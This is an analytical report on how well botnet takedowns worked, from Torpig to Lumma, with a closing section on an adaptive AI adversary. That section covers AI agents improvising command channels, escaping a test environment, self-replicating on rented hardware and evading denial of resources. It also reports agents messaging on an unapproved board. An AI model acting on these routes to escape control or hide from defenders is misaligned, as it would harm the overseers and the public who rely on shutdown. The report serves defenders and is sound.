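Counting IP addresses over a shorter period removes most of the error caused by machines changing address. Torpig's bots reported every 20 minutes, so every machine that was switched on reported within an hour, and few changed address in that time. Hourly counts of machines and addresses differed by 1.3% on average, while daily counts differed by 36.5%. But an hourly count misses machines that are off. Torpig averaged about 49,000 active machines at a time, roughly a quarter of the total.

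The takeover also shows that the four measures can give different results. The researchers held the right domains and received the bots' reports, yet they counted about 49,000 new infections during the ten days. They did not control Mebroot, the program that had installed Torpig. On 4 February the operators used Mebroot to send out a new version of Torpig that computed different domain names, and the researchers lost the botnet.

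Harm was much harder to measure. In ten days the bots sent in 1,660 card numbers and login details for 8,310 financial accounts. Even with every stolen record, the researchers could only estimate the criminals' likely income at between $83,000 and $8.3 million, based on the black-market prices they found. The victims' losses may have been different.

### What three takedowns missed

Few outsiders can see a botnet's traffic directly. Nadji and colleagues instead judged past takedowns using a large North American internet provider's records of which domain names had resolved to which IP addresses.

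Researchers in one study began with the domains listed in a court order and found the IP addresses those domains had pointed to in the week before the takedown. They then looked for other domains that had pointed to the same addresses. An operator often replaces a blocked domain but keeps the server, so the old and new domains share an address.

Innocent sites can share that address too. The researchers removed the 10,000 most popular sites and picked out two groups from the rest: names that known malware had contacted, and names that an automated scoring system rated as probably malicious. They compared each group with the names that defenders had taken:

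ratio = median daily lookups of the group / median daily lookups of the names taken

A ratio above 1 suggests that the takedown missed something. The researchers calculated it over the 14 days around each of three Microsoft operations.

| Takedown | Names contacted by known malware | Names with a poor score | All names on the same servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
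| Zeus, March 2012 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 14.3 |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 | 654.9 |

The 3322.org takedown was the worst case. The domain's owner let customers create subdomains, many of which served malware. Microsoft took over the domain's name server and sent the subdomains it considered malicious to a sinkhole. But malware on the same servers also used names outside 3322.org, which the operation did not touch. Microsoft's name server also kept answering for the subdomains the company had not flagged, so some that were probably malicious got more reliable service than before.

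In the Zeus case, Microsoft redirected many domain names that the court order did not list, some before the date in the order. The ratio for poorly scored names falls from 3.9 to 2.2 when measured against all the names Microsoft redirected. Another defender's sinkhole lost traffic at the same time, apparently because the two had not agreed on who would take which names.

The figures for poorly scored names depend on the accuracy of the scoring system, which the researchers couldn't check because they had no independent list of malicious names. The last column is even weaker evidence. Only 3% of the names on the Zeus servers met the researchers' own test for being malicious. The data also end within days of each takedown, so they can't show a later recovery. Nadji and colleagues call the Kelihos operation largely a success, but new versions of the malware soon appeared.

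One proposed procedure would find domain names that a takedown might miss before it begins. Defenders list the domain names that share the known servers, run the related malware while making its main server appear unavailable, and add any new names it tries. They repeat this until they find no new names. If the malware also generates domain names by algorithm or uses a peer-to-peer network, they plan for this before suspending any domains.

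Defenders have to choose how many domain names to suspend. Suspending every name on the Zeus servers would have affected up to 7.5 million more lookups a day at one provider, compared with 1.6 million for only the poorly scored names. The researchers call suspending every name the "nuclear" option and would reserve it for botnets dangerous enough to justify the damage to innocent sites.

They also want independent arbitrators to decide these cases, as in ICANN's process for trademark disputes, which handled over 2,500 cases in its first year. This could be cheaper than a court and provide more oversight. But Microsoft had found ICANN's dispute process too slow for Waledac, so the arbitrators would have to suspend names first and hear objections afterwards.

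### Conficker after six years

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, measured how quickly people clean infected machines after defenders cut the machines off from their operators. Conficker suited this because its operators had abandoned it, so a falling count could not mean that they had taken machines back. The researchers used sinkhole records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted addresses by the hour, for the reason Torpig illustrates, and adjusted for each country's number of broadband subscribers.

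Infections grew until about the end of 2010, two years after Microsoft had released the patch, and then declined steadily. In the median country the rate of decline was 0.009 a week:

share still infected after *t* weeks = e^(−0.009*t*)

After a year, the number of infected machines had fallen 37% from its peak. At that rate, it takes 77 weeks to halve the number and almost five years to cut it by 90%. Infections fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and by over 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

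Some countries had set up national centres that passed sinkhole data to internet providers and helped customers remove malware. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on clean-up rates. If the centres had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the observed one more than half the time (p = 0.54).

That test is weak because only a handful of the 62 countries had such a programme, and a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's work on Conficker was done before the centre opened in 2010. The providers may have ignored Conficker because it was no longer receiving orders. Two North American providers that warned their customers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

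In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected. Much of the apparent cleanup may therefore have come from people replacing their computers. Countries with more unlicensed software had higher infection peaks, perhaps because users of pirated Windows often turn off automatic updates.

Infected machines that have been cut off from their controllers still deserve attention because they may carry other malware. About 15% of the addresses that contacted a GameOver Zeus sinkhole also appeared in Conficker records. Changing and shared addresses may inflate that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still found a 6% overlap.

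### Which botnets came back

The TrickBot and Emotet botnets show how one takedown can affect another. TrickBot began as a bank-password stealer and later helped ransomware gangs enter companies. Microsoft obtained a court order against it in October 2020 and soon reported disabling 94% of the servers it had identified, but the operators kept adding new ones.

Emotet spread by email and installed other criminals' malware. In January 2021, police in several countries took over its servers and used them to send infected machines an update that deleted Emotet in April. In November, machines infected with TrickBot began installing new copies of Emotet.

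The table adds Lumma and some earlier cases. Two of these come from eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns*: the botnet Bredolab, which installed other malware, and the seizure of Rustock's servers.

| Takedown | What defenders did | What they left untouched | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, from February 2009 | Blocked the generated names | Infected machines | The operators reached part of it that spring, then abandoned it |
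| Bredolab, October 2010 | Seized 143 servers and arrested the operator | Possibly other criminals' copies | New samples kept appearing |
| Rustock, March 2011 | Seized servers in seven US cities | Operators and infected machines | No known return |
| Coreflood, April 2011 | Replaced the servers and disabled the malware | Operators and many machines abroad | No known return |
| Kelihos, September 2011 | Cut the domains and isolated the bots | Operators | A new version within months |
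| TrickBot, October 2020 | Disabled most servers | Operators, some servers and infected machines | New servers within days |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Took the servers and deleted the malware | Core operators and TrickBot's machines | Back in November 2021 |
| Lumma, May 2025 | Took 2,300 domains, the control panel and marketplaces | The developer and possibly the fallbacks | Normal activity by July 2025 |

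Lumma's malware contained nine command domains, which changed often. If these failed, it looked for a current domain on Steam profiles and Telegram channels, according to The Hacker News (2025). Microsoft didn't mention any action against those pages in its announcement, so they may have survived.

Trend Micro's *Back to Business* (2025) reports the developer's claim that his server was beyond the reach of the police, who instead broke in through its remote-management system and erased the disks and backups twice. He also said he later restored access. Nobody has confirmed his account. Trend Micro saw attacks on its customers dip slightly in May and return to usual levels during June and July. The takedown came around mid-May, so a monthly figure could hide a sharper drop that lasted only a week or two.

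Arrests do not explain these outcomes well. Bredolab continued to appear after police caught the man who ran it, possibly because other people had the code, while Rustock stayed down even though its operators were free. Removing the malware from infected machines does not generally explain them either. Emotet returned after police had deleted it, and Conficker's operators never regained control of a million machines that were still infected.

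How well a takedown worked seems to depend most on how completely it cut operators off from their bots. Defenders left the operators of Conficker and Rustock with almost no way to reach theirs. Parts of TrickBot and Lumma kept working, and both recovered within days or weeks. Emotet took ten months to recover and needed another botnet's help. But even a complete cut doesn't stop operators from infecting new machines, as those of Kelihos did and Glupteba's probably did. Arrests might do more to prevent that kind of return, but several people may use the same malware, as with Bredolab.

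This conclusion rests on eight cases, an average of only one for each possible combination of the three yes-or-no factors. The factors also occur together. Coreflood, for example, lost its servers and had its malware disabled in the same operation, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more. The reasoning is also partly circular, because people tend to call a cut complete after seeing that the botnet stayed down. The sample is limited to large, well-publicised botnets that companies and police chose to attack. USENIX's *Revisiting Takedowns*, the summary of a discussion led by one of Nadji's co-authors, says that only a handful of operations can be objectively evaluated and called a success. Sality and Glassworm, both cut in 2026, are too recent to count.

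### Is repeated disruption worth the cost?

Critics have called takedowns futile for years. After the second Kelihos operation, CircleID (2012) argued that defenders had disrupted some of the gang's campaigns but not the gang, which quickly released a new version. In eWeek's *Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says*, a security executive named Foster said that criminals had rebuilt nearly every botnet. He wondered whether takedowns were "done by the marketing team rather than the technical security teams".

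Foster blamed poor cooperation, careless analysis and the lack of arrests, so his complaint is mainly about badly prepared takedowns. He is also not independent of the research described above, because his company, Damballa, supplied the lookup records for Nadji and colleagues and employed one of the researchers.

Microsoft replies that rebuilding takes criminals time and money, and that disrupting one popular tool affects everyone who rents it. Lumma's developer had claimed about 400 active customers in 2023. His customers also had to decide whether to trust him again. He told them that police had replaced the control panel with a fake one that collected their network addresses and tried to use their webcams. True or not, this claim gave them a reason to leave. According to Trend Micro, the group then moved away from public forums. This probably made new customers harder to find.

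Some of Lumma's customers may have switched to a competitor. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found that Vidar, another password stealer, filled gaps after Lumma was disrupted. Such switching would hurt Lumma's developer but leave the public with a much smaller benefit.

The number of thefts a takedown prevents depends partly on how many rival malware replaces. The FBI identified at least 1.7 million thefts of data with Lumma, according to The Record. That is about 57,000 a month over the roughly 30 months before the takedown. If the operation halved that number for one month, it would have prevented about 28,000 thefts, or 14,000 if rival malware replaced half of them, or none if it replaced them all. Nobody has published the actual reduction, the share that moved to rivals or the cost of the operation.

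Operators may also learn from takedowns to build stronger systems, as those behind GameOver Zeus and Kimwolf did after earlier losses. Before the Lumma takedown, its operators hid their servers behind Cloudflare, a large network that also serves many legitimate sites. Afterwards they relied more on Russian hosting companies, which Trend Micro thinks may respond less to police. Bacudo (2026), in *LummaStealer returns post-takedown with ClickFix ruse*, reports that the security company Bitdefender also saw a move to bulletproof hosts.

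A bulletproof host, which ignores complaints, is harder to shut down but easier to block. A company that blocked Cloudflare would cut its staff off from much of the web, but few of them are likely to need a site on a bulletproof host. Lumma therefore gave up some of its ability to blend in with legitimate traffic in exchange for protection from seizure.

Lumma still recovered strongly. Trend Micro saw another rise in its activity from the week of 20 October 2025, and Bitdefender described a further surge in February 2026 (Paganini, 2026, *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption*). The evidence supports Microsoft's claim that takedowns impose costs, but not the stronger claim that the Lumma operation had a lasting effect on password theft.

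Repeating a takedown makes the most sense when each round takes little work. The first operation against a botnet requires months of analysis and a lawsuit, but later rounds can reuse much of that work if the malware has changed little. A court order that lets the plaintiff add domains as they appear, like the one in the BadBox case, also avoids the need for a new lawsuit each time. If the operator has switched to a different kind of channel, defenders have to repeat most of the original work.

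## What the record predicts for an adaptive AI adversary

A second takedown takes less work than the first when the malware has changed little in between. Defenders could lose that advantage against an adaptive AI adversary, meaning an AI system, or a person using one, that can choose new methods while an operation is under way. The term covers three quite different cases: a person who uses AI to write and maintain malware, malware that sends questions to a model on a company's servers, and an agent that runs on its own copy of a model. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person choosing each one.)

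### Which of the three exist

People already use AI routinely to maintain malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that APT41, the group behind the Google Calendar channel, asked Google's model Gemini in August 2025 for help with code for a command-channel program. The May 2026 tracker reports that another Chinese group, APT27, used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network of relay devices. Takedowns still work on these familiar kinds of channel as they did before. The main change is that the operator may rebuild sooner. CyberInsider describes a criminal who used several AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in under six hours.

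Malware that calls a hosted model is newer. Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw it in a live operation in June 2025, when the Russian state group APT28 used PromptSteal against Ukraine. PromptSteal contained plain-English requests instead of the ready-made commands found in older malware. It sent the requests to a model on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and ran whatever Windows commands came back. The requests never changed, so PromptSteal adapted very little. PromptFlux was meant to adapt more, by having Gemini keep rewriting its code so that antivirus programs would not recognise it. But Google judged that PromptFlux was still in testing and could not yet compromise a device.

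PromptSpy, which runs on Android phones, comes closer to adapting. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of the screen, and Gemini returns the place to tap or swipe. The goal is separate from the rest of the request, so Google thinks the developers meant the malware to perform many tasks. Google doesn't give a number of victims. SesameOp, which used OpenAI's message storage, belongs in none of the three groups because it never used a model.

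The closest case to an agent running on its own model became public in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an exposed server running exploit_agent, a program that used both hosted and local models. The program analyzed newly released patches for web applications, identified the flaw each one fixed, and wrote and launched attacks on it. Google said it had not previously seen attackers automate this work without a person in the loop. However, someone had set up the program and given it access to the models, and a note in its settings labeled it a pilot. Nothing in the account suggests that exploit_agent tried to copy itself or find its own hardware.

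Malware operators have faced takedowns for almost two decades, and their responses show four main patterns. They move to places where fewer parties can or will act against them. Most of their channels still depend on some company. If their malware cannot change, defenders can defeat it once they understand it. Operators also adapt only as much as pressure forces them to. Each pattern should apply to AI only where its cause also applies.

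### Moving to where fewer parties will act

Operators who lost domain names turned to generated names, public web pages and blockchains, and Lumma's operators moved to hosting companies that ignore complaints. People who misuse AI models have begun to adapt in a similar way. When a company bans an account, they open another. The May 2026 report describes one Chinese group that tried a script for registering premium accounts automatically, and a second group that pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models so that losing one mattered less. Criminals also resell stolen access. Help Net Security reports prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the word fragments companies count to measure model use.

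Attackers who take this route end up using models that anyone can download. A company can't revoke a model stored on a criminal's own disk, just as it can't delete a blockchain record. The local models in exploit_agent suggest that some attackers already use such models.

A server address works equally well whether bots read it from a blockchain or a web page, but an operator who switches to a downloaded model may have to settle for a weaker one, because downloadable models have generally been less capable than the best hosted ones. An operator who wants the strongest model therefore has to risk a ban. If downloadable models catch up, he will have much less reason to take that risk.

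### Depending on a company

Kimwolf and Glupteba stored addresses on blockchains, but their bots still read them through other companies' gateways. Malware that calls a hosted model depends on the model company in much the same way.

PromptFlux shows how useful it can be for defenders to look for what stays fixed in malware. One version contained instructions for Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour. Had it worked on 1,000 machines, it would have produced 24,000 versions a day, far too many for a list of known malicious files. But the instructions required each new version to keep the same API key. Google could have stopped all the rewriting at once by disabling that key.

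PromptSpy's operators can send infected phones a new API key and a new server address through the command channel, so revoking the key alone would gain little time. Defenders also have to cut the command channel, just as they have to act against both a dead drop and the server it names. PromptSpy's channel is a connection to an ordinary server, which a hosting company can switch off.

Stolen access is more awkward to cut off, because closing the account also locks out its rightful owner. QuietVault, which steals programmers' credentials, uses AI tools that the victim has already installed. In another case, a botnet used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to models in about 24 hours before someone revoked the credentials. That was faster than most of the takedowns described so far, but an agent can do a lot of work in a day.

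The model company also receives far more information than a gateway does, because it gets the task itself and not just a request for a record. An Iranian state group once asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the domain name of its command server and its encryption key, and Google Threat Intelligence Group used both to disrupt the group's campaign. Criminals who avoid the big companies may still be exposed to them. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 found that AI services sold to criminals as independent could rely on commercial models underneath.

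An agent on its own copy of a model has no such company watching it. It depends instead on whoever supplies the hardware.

### Losing once defenders understand the malware

Sality's fixed protocol let defenders study it for years and then use it against its operator. Domain-generation algorithms and dead drops have a similar weakness, since defenders can learn from the malware's code where the bots will look.

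An agent that can make new plans weakens this pattern in two ways. First, it needs fewer orders. A bot that loses its operator mostly sits idle, but an agent with a goal and a working model can keep operating without one, so cutting its command channel may not stop it.

The agent may also not need a prearranged rendezvous. Two friends separated in a strange city without phones might both go to the main railway station because each expects the other to think of it. An agent that has lost contact could reason the same way about where its operator, or another copy of itself, would probably look. Analysts can't extract that location beforehand because it isn't written in the agent's code.

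There is some evidence that agents can improvise a channel. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that in July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated the incident separately. Its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, says that agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on a board nobody had approved.

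Improvising has its own weaknesses. The two sides have to think of the same place, and the attempt fails if they don't. Defenders who have the same model and instructions can also run their own copy and see where it goes. Suppose the agent would choose a particular website 5% of the time. The chance that it turns up at least once in 100 trials is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

Defenders could run trials with a copy of the agent to find most of the likely meeting places, then watch them. The trials would be less reliable if the real agent had learned things that the copy had not, which it probably would have after weeks of activity. Defenders would have only probable locations, not the exact list they had for Conficker.

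An agent also has to tell its operator's messages from a defender's. If it checks signatures, it carries a fixed public key, as a bot does. If it judges messages by plausibility, a defender could try to write a convincing one.

None of the malware in Google's reports is known to look for a new meeting place in this way. The attack frameworks that criminals used in 2026 have the related ability to change tactics depending on how a target responds, but a person still controls the server they run on.

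### Adapting only under pressure

Most operators did less than they could have to resist seizure. Few used unpredictable seeds or backup dead drops, and Kimwolf's operators moved to a blockchain name only after losing several domains. Changing a channel takes effort, and most operators probably faced too little pressure to do it.

AI reduces the effort of adding a command channel. If an operator can have one written and tested in an afternoon, he might add it before he needs it. PromptSpy's replaceable keys and servers may be an early example, since Google Threat Intelligence Group believes its developers anticipated that defenders would block them. But Glassworm's four channels show that an operator can also prepare without any known help from a model.

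So far, many attackers who use agents seem to follow the old pattern. Google says the attackers' frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Attackers presumably accept this because they still get what they want. Google expects the tools to become stealthier as they improve, and pressure from defenders would give attackers a reason to hide them better.

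The pattern in the malware record is a poor guide to an agent acting on its own, because it reflects people who weighed their time against their profits and usually chose the option that took the least effort. An agent that expected someone to shut it down might set up backup channels from the start, since doing so would take only some computing time. This is conjecture, because the record contains no such agent.

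### What an agent needs and a bot does not

A bot is a small program that uses a little of someone else's computer. Kimwolf, for example, runs on TV boxes. An AI agent also needs a model, which defenders could take away.

If the agent uses a hosted model, it may consist of only a few files of instructions and notes. These are as easy to copy as a bot, but every copy that shares an account stops working when the company hosting the model closes that account.

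If the agent runs its own copy, it needs enough memory for the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A large model might have 1.05 trillion of these numbers, or parameters. People often compress them to 4 bits each, and there are 8 bits in a byte:

1.05 trillion × 4 / 8 = 525 billion bytes, or about 525 GB

A common type of data-centre processor has 80 GB of memory, so the model's 525 GB of weights would fill most of the memory on seven of them. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Copying the weights over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take almost 12 hours, whereas the Bitcoin messages that redirected Glupteba's bots were at most 80 bytes long.

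Smaller models need much less:

| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits each | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | A server with eight 80 GB processors |
| 32 billion | 16 GB | A gaming computer with a 24 GB graphics card |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | Many ordinary laptops |

The model that PromptSteal called has 32 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a single gaming computer. No model company could cut off access to it there. Millions of homes have such computers, so defenders can't rely on a few data centres refusing service.

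But PromptSteal used its model only to generate one-line commands, which an ordinary program could have stored. This is no evidence that a model of this size could run an operation for weeks and rebuild it after a takedown. The owner of an infected gaming computer might also notice that it had become slow and hot. The most important number here is the size of model that a capable agent needs, which will probably fall as small models improve.

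A botnet could in principle run a model by pooling the memory of many weak machines. Each machine would hold part of the model and pass its results to the next for every token, which would be very slow over home internet connections.

### Would cutting off resources work?

Some people argue that an AI agent would find it easier to commit crimes than to spend the proceeds on computing. Relatively few companies own large amounts of suitable hardware, and they can ask who their customers are. An agent that makes more copies of itself also uses more hardware and becomes easier to find.

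One case in Google's September 2026 report, as SecurityBrief US describes it, fits this argument. An intruder got into an organisation's cloud account, switched on its AI services and asked for a higher quota of graphics hardware. The cloud company can refuse such a request. Someone also has to pay for the stolen computing, and in incidents handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, an amount an owner is likely to notice.

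Those incidents support the doubters as well, because the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped them. Suppose a data-centre processor costs $2 an hour to rent. Eight of them cost

8 × $2 × 24 = $384 a day

and $1 million would pay for them for about seven years. A thief who runs up $100,000 in a day gets caught for being greedy. An agent that spent $384 a day on a large company's account might go unnoticed for much longer.

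In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024 before Google had reported any of the malware described above, METR considered AI agents that escape human control, earn money, buy hardware and run more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to their reaching large numbers. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market in business email scams would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thought that competent agents could probably hide most of their hardware from the authorities. But it noted that many things would have to go wrong together, and was unsure that such agents would ever be an important threat. Because the analysis rests on estimates and conversations with experts, it is best read as describing a possibility that nobody had ruled out in 2024.

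The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested some of the required skills. Its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, include renting a server, copying a model's weights and earning money. The best models could rent computing from cloud companies and copy weights that had only simple protection, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. By December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put success on its self-replication tests at 60%, up from 5% in 2023, but AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tests are simplified, and no hosting company or investigator is trying to stop the model. Models have improved since 2025, so the failures are weaker evidence now.

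Companies can make identity checks stricter, which is encouraging for supporters of denial. But stricter checks would do little to stop an agent that uses a stolen account, whose owner has already passed a check.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the think tank RAND, examines what governments could do as a last resort against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. It assesses three options: damaging electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, shutting down the global internet, and deploying specialised AI tools against the rogue system. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) summarises the findings as bleak. None of the options was reliable, an electromagnetic pulse could provoke nuclear retaliation, and the internet has no single place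 from which to switch it off.

These findings have little bearing on closing accounts or disconnecting servers at an earlier stage, since the study starts after the AI has spread. An agent on one rented server resembles a botnet with one command server, and a single hosting company can shut it down. Thousands of copies on private computers in many countries would be more like a peer-to-peer botnet, but they might not keep the lists of neighbours that let defenders infiltrate Sality. Both sides of the argument could therefore be right about different stages. Denying an agent accounts and servers looks promising while it still needs a large model and has few copies, but much less so later. That is a reason to decide in advance who would act and on what evidence.

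Evidence of who is behind an attack may be hard to get quickly. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correct attribution emerged as a key need because it would shape how other countries responded. Defenders of ordinary networks have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since traffic from a criminal's AI agent may look the same as traffic from a runaway one.

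### What defenders gain from AI

Defenders can use the same models. Much of the work in a takedown is reading disguised code to find a domain-generation algorithm or a backup channel, and models can speed this up. Google's VirusTotal already uses one to examine every add-on published in the marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw and block those that look malicious. A similar check might have caught some of Glassworm's extensions, though not those that were harmless when first published.

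Faster analysis helps only where analysis causes the delay. A model might have worked out Conficker C's algorithm in hours instead of days, but ICANN would still have needed weeks to reach all the registries. Google Drive would have responded to abuse reports sooner only if better analysis had produced evidence that reviewers could accept more quickly. Delays at registries and in abuse review matter more against an operator who can rebuild in six hours. Providers could agree beforehand what evidence justifies an immediate suspension, and courts could let plaintiffs add new addresses to an existing order, as in the BadBox case.

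Khaama Press quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, as saying that defenders will "have to embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind. Google sells such a defence, but the reasoning is sound for work that a program can safely do alone, such as collecting each new server address from a blockchain. Suspending domains automatically is riskier. More than half of the registered names that investigators checked in the 2017 Avalanche round were harmless, and an automated system could wrongly suspend such names within seconds.

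AI also creates work for defenders. After the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, patched two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online. Help Net Security reports that security researchers had to check each one. Attackers' models also make mistakes that help defenders. In one family of malware used against Ukraine, comments in the code marked which parts were only filler.

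### Where the comparison with malware breaks down

People who take down botnets assume that there is a human operator. Police can arrest him, a court can enter a default judgment against him, and repeated losses may persuade him to quit. These remedies remain useful against a person who uses AI. An agent acting on its own can't be arrested, and there is no reason to expect it to quit when its costs rise, although it would still have to pay them. Court orders to hosting companies and registries should work much as before, since those companies also disconnected the botnets in earlier cases.

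Most bots run on victims' computers, whereas an agent's model may run on hardware rented in its own name or its operator's. A hosting company can switch off rented hardware and keep the disks as evidence without harming a bystander, so an agent running on it is easier to deal with in this respect than a botnet.

An AI agent that doesn't need orders is harder to count than ordinary bots. Isolated bots keep contacting the sinkhole, where defenders can count them, but the agent has no reason to contact anything. Silence after a takedown could therefore mean that it has stopped or that it is still running somewhere else.
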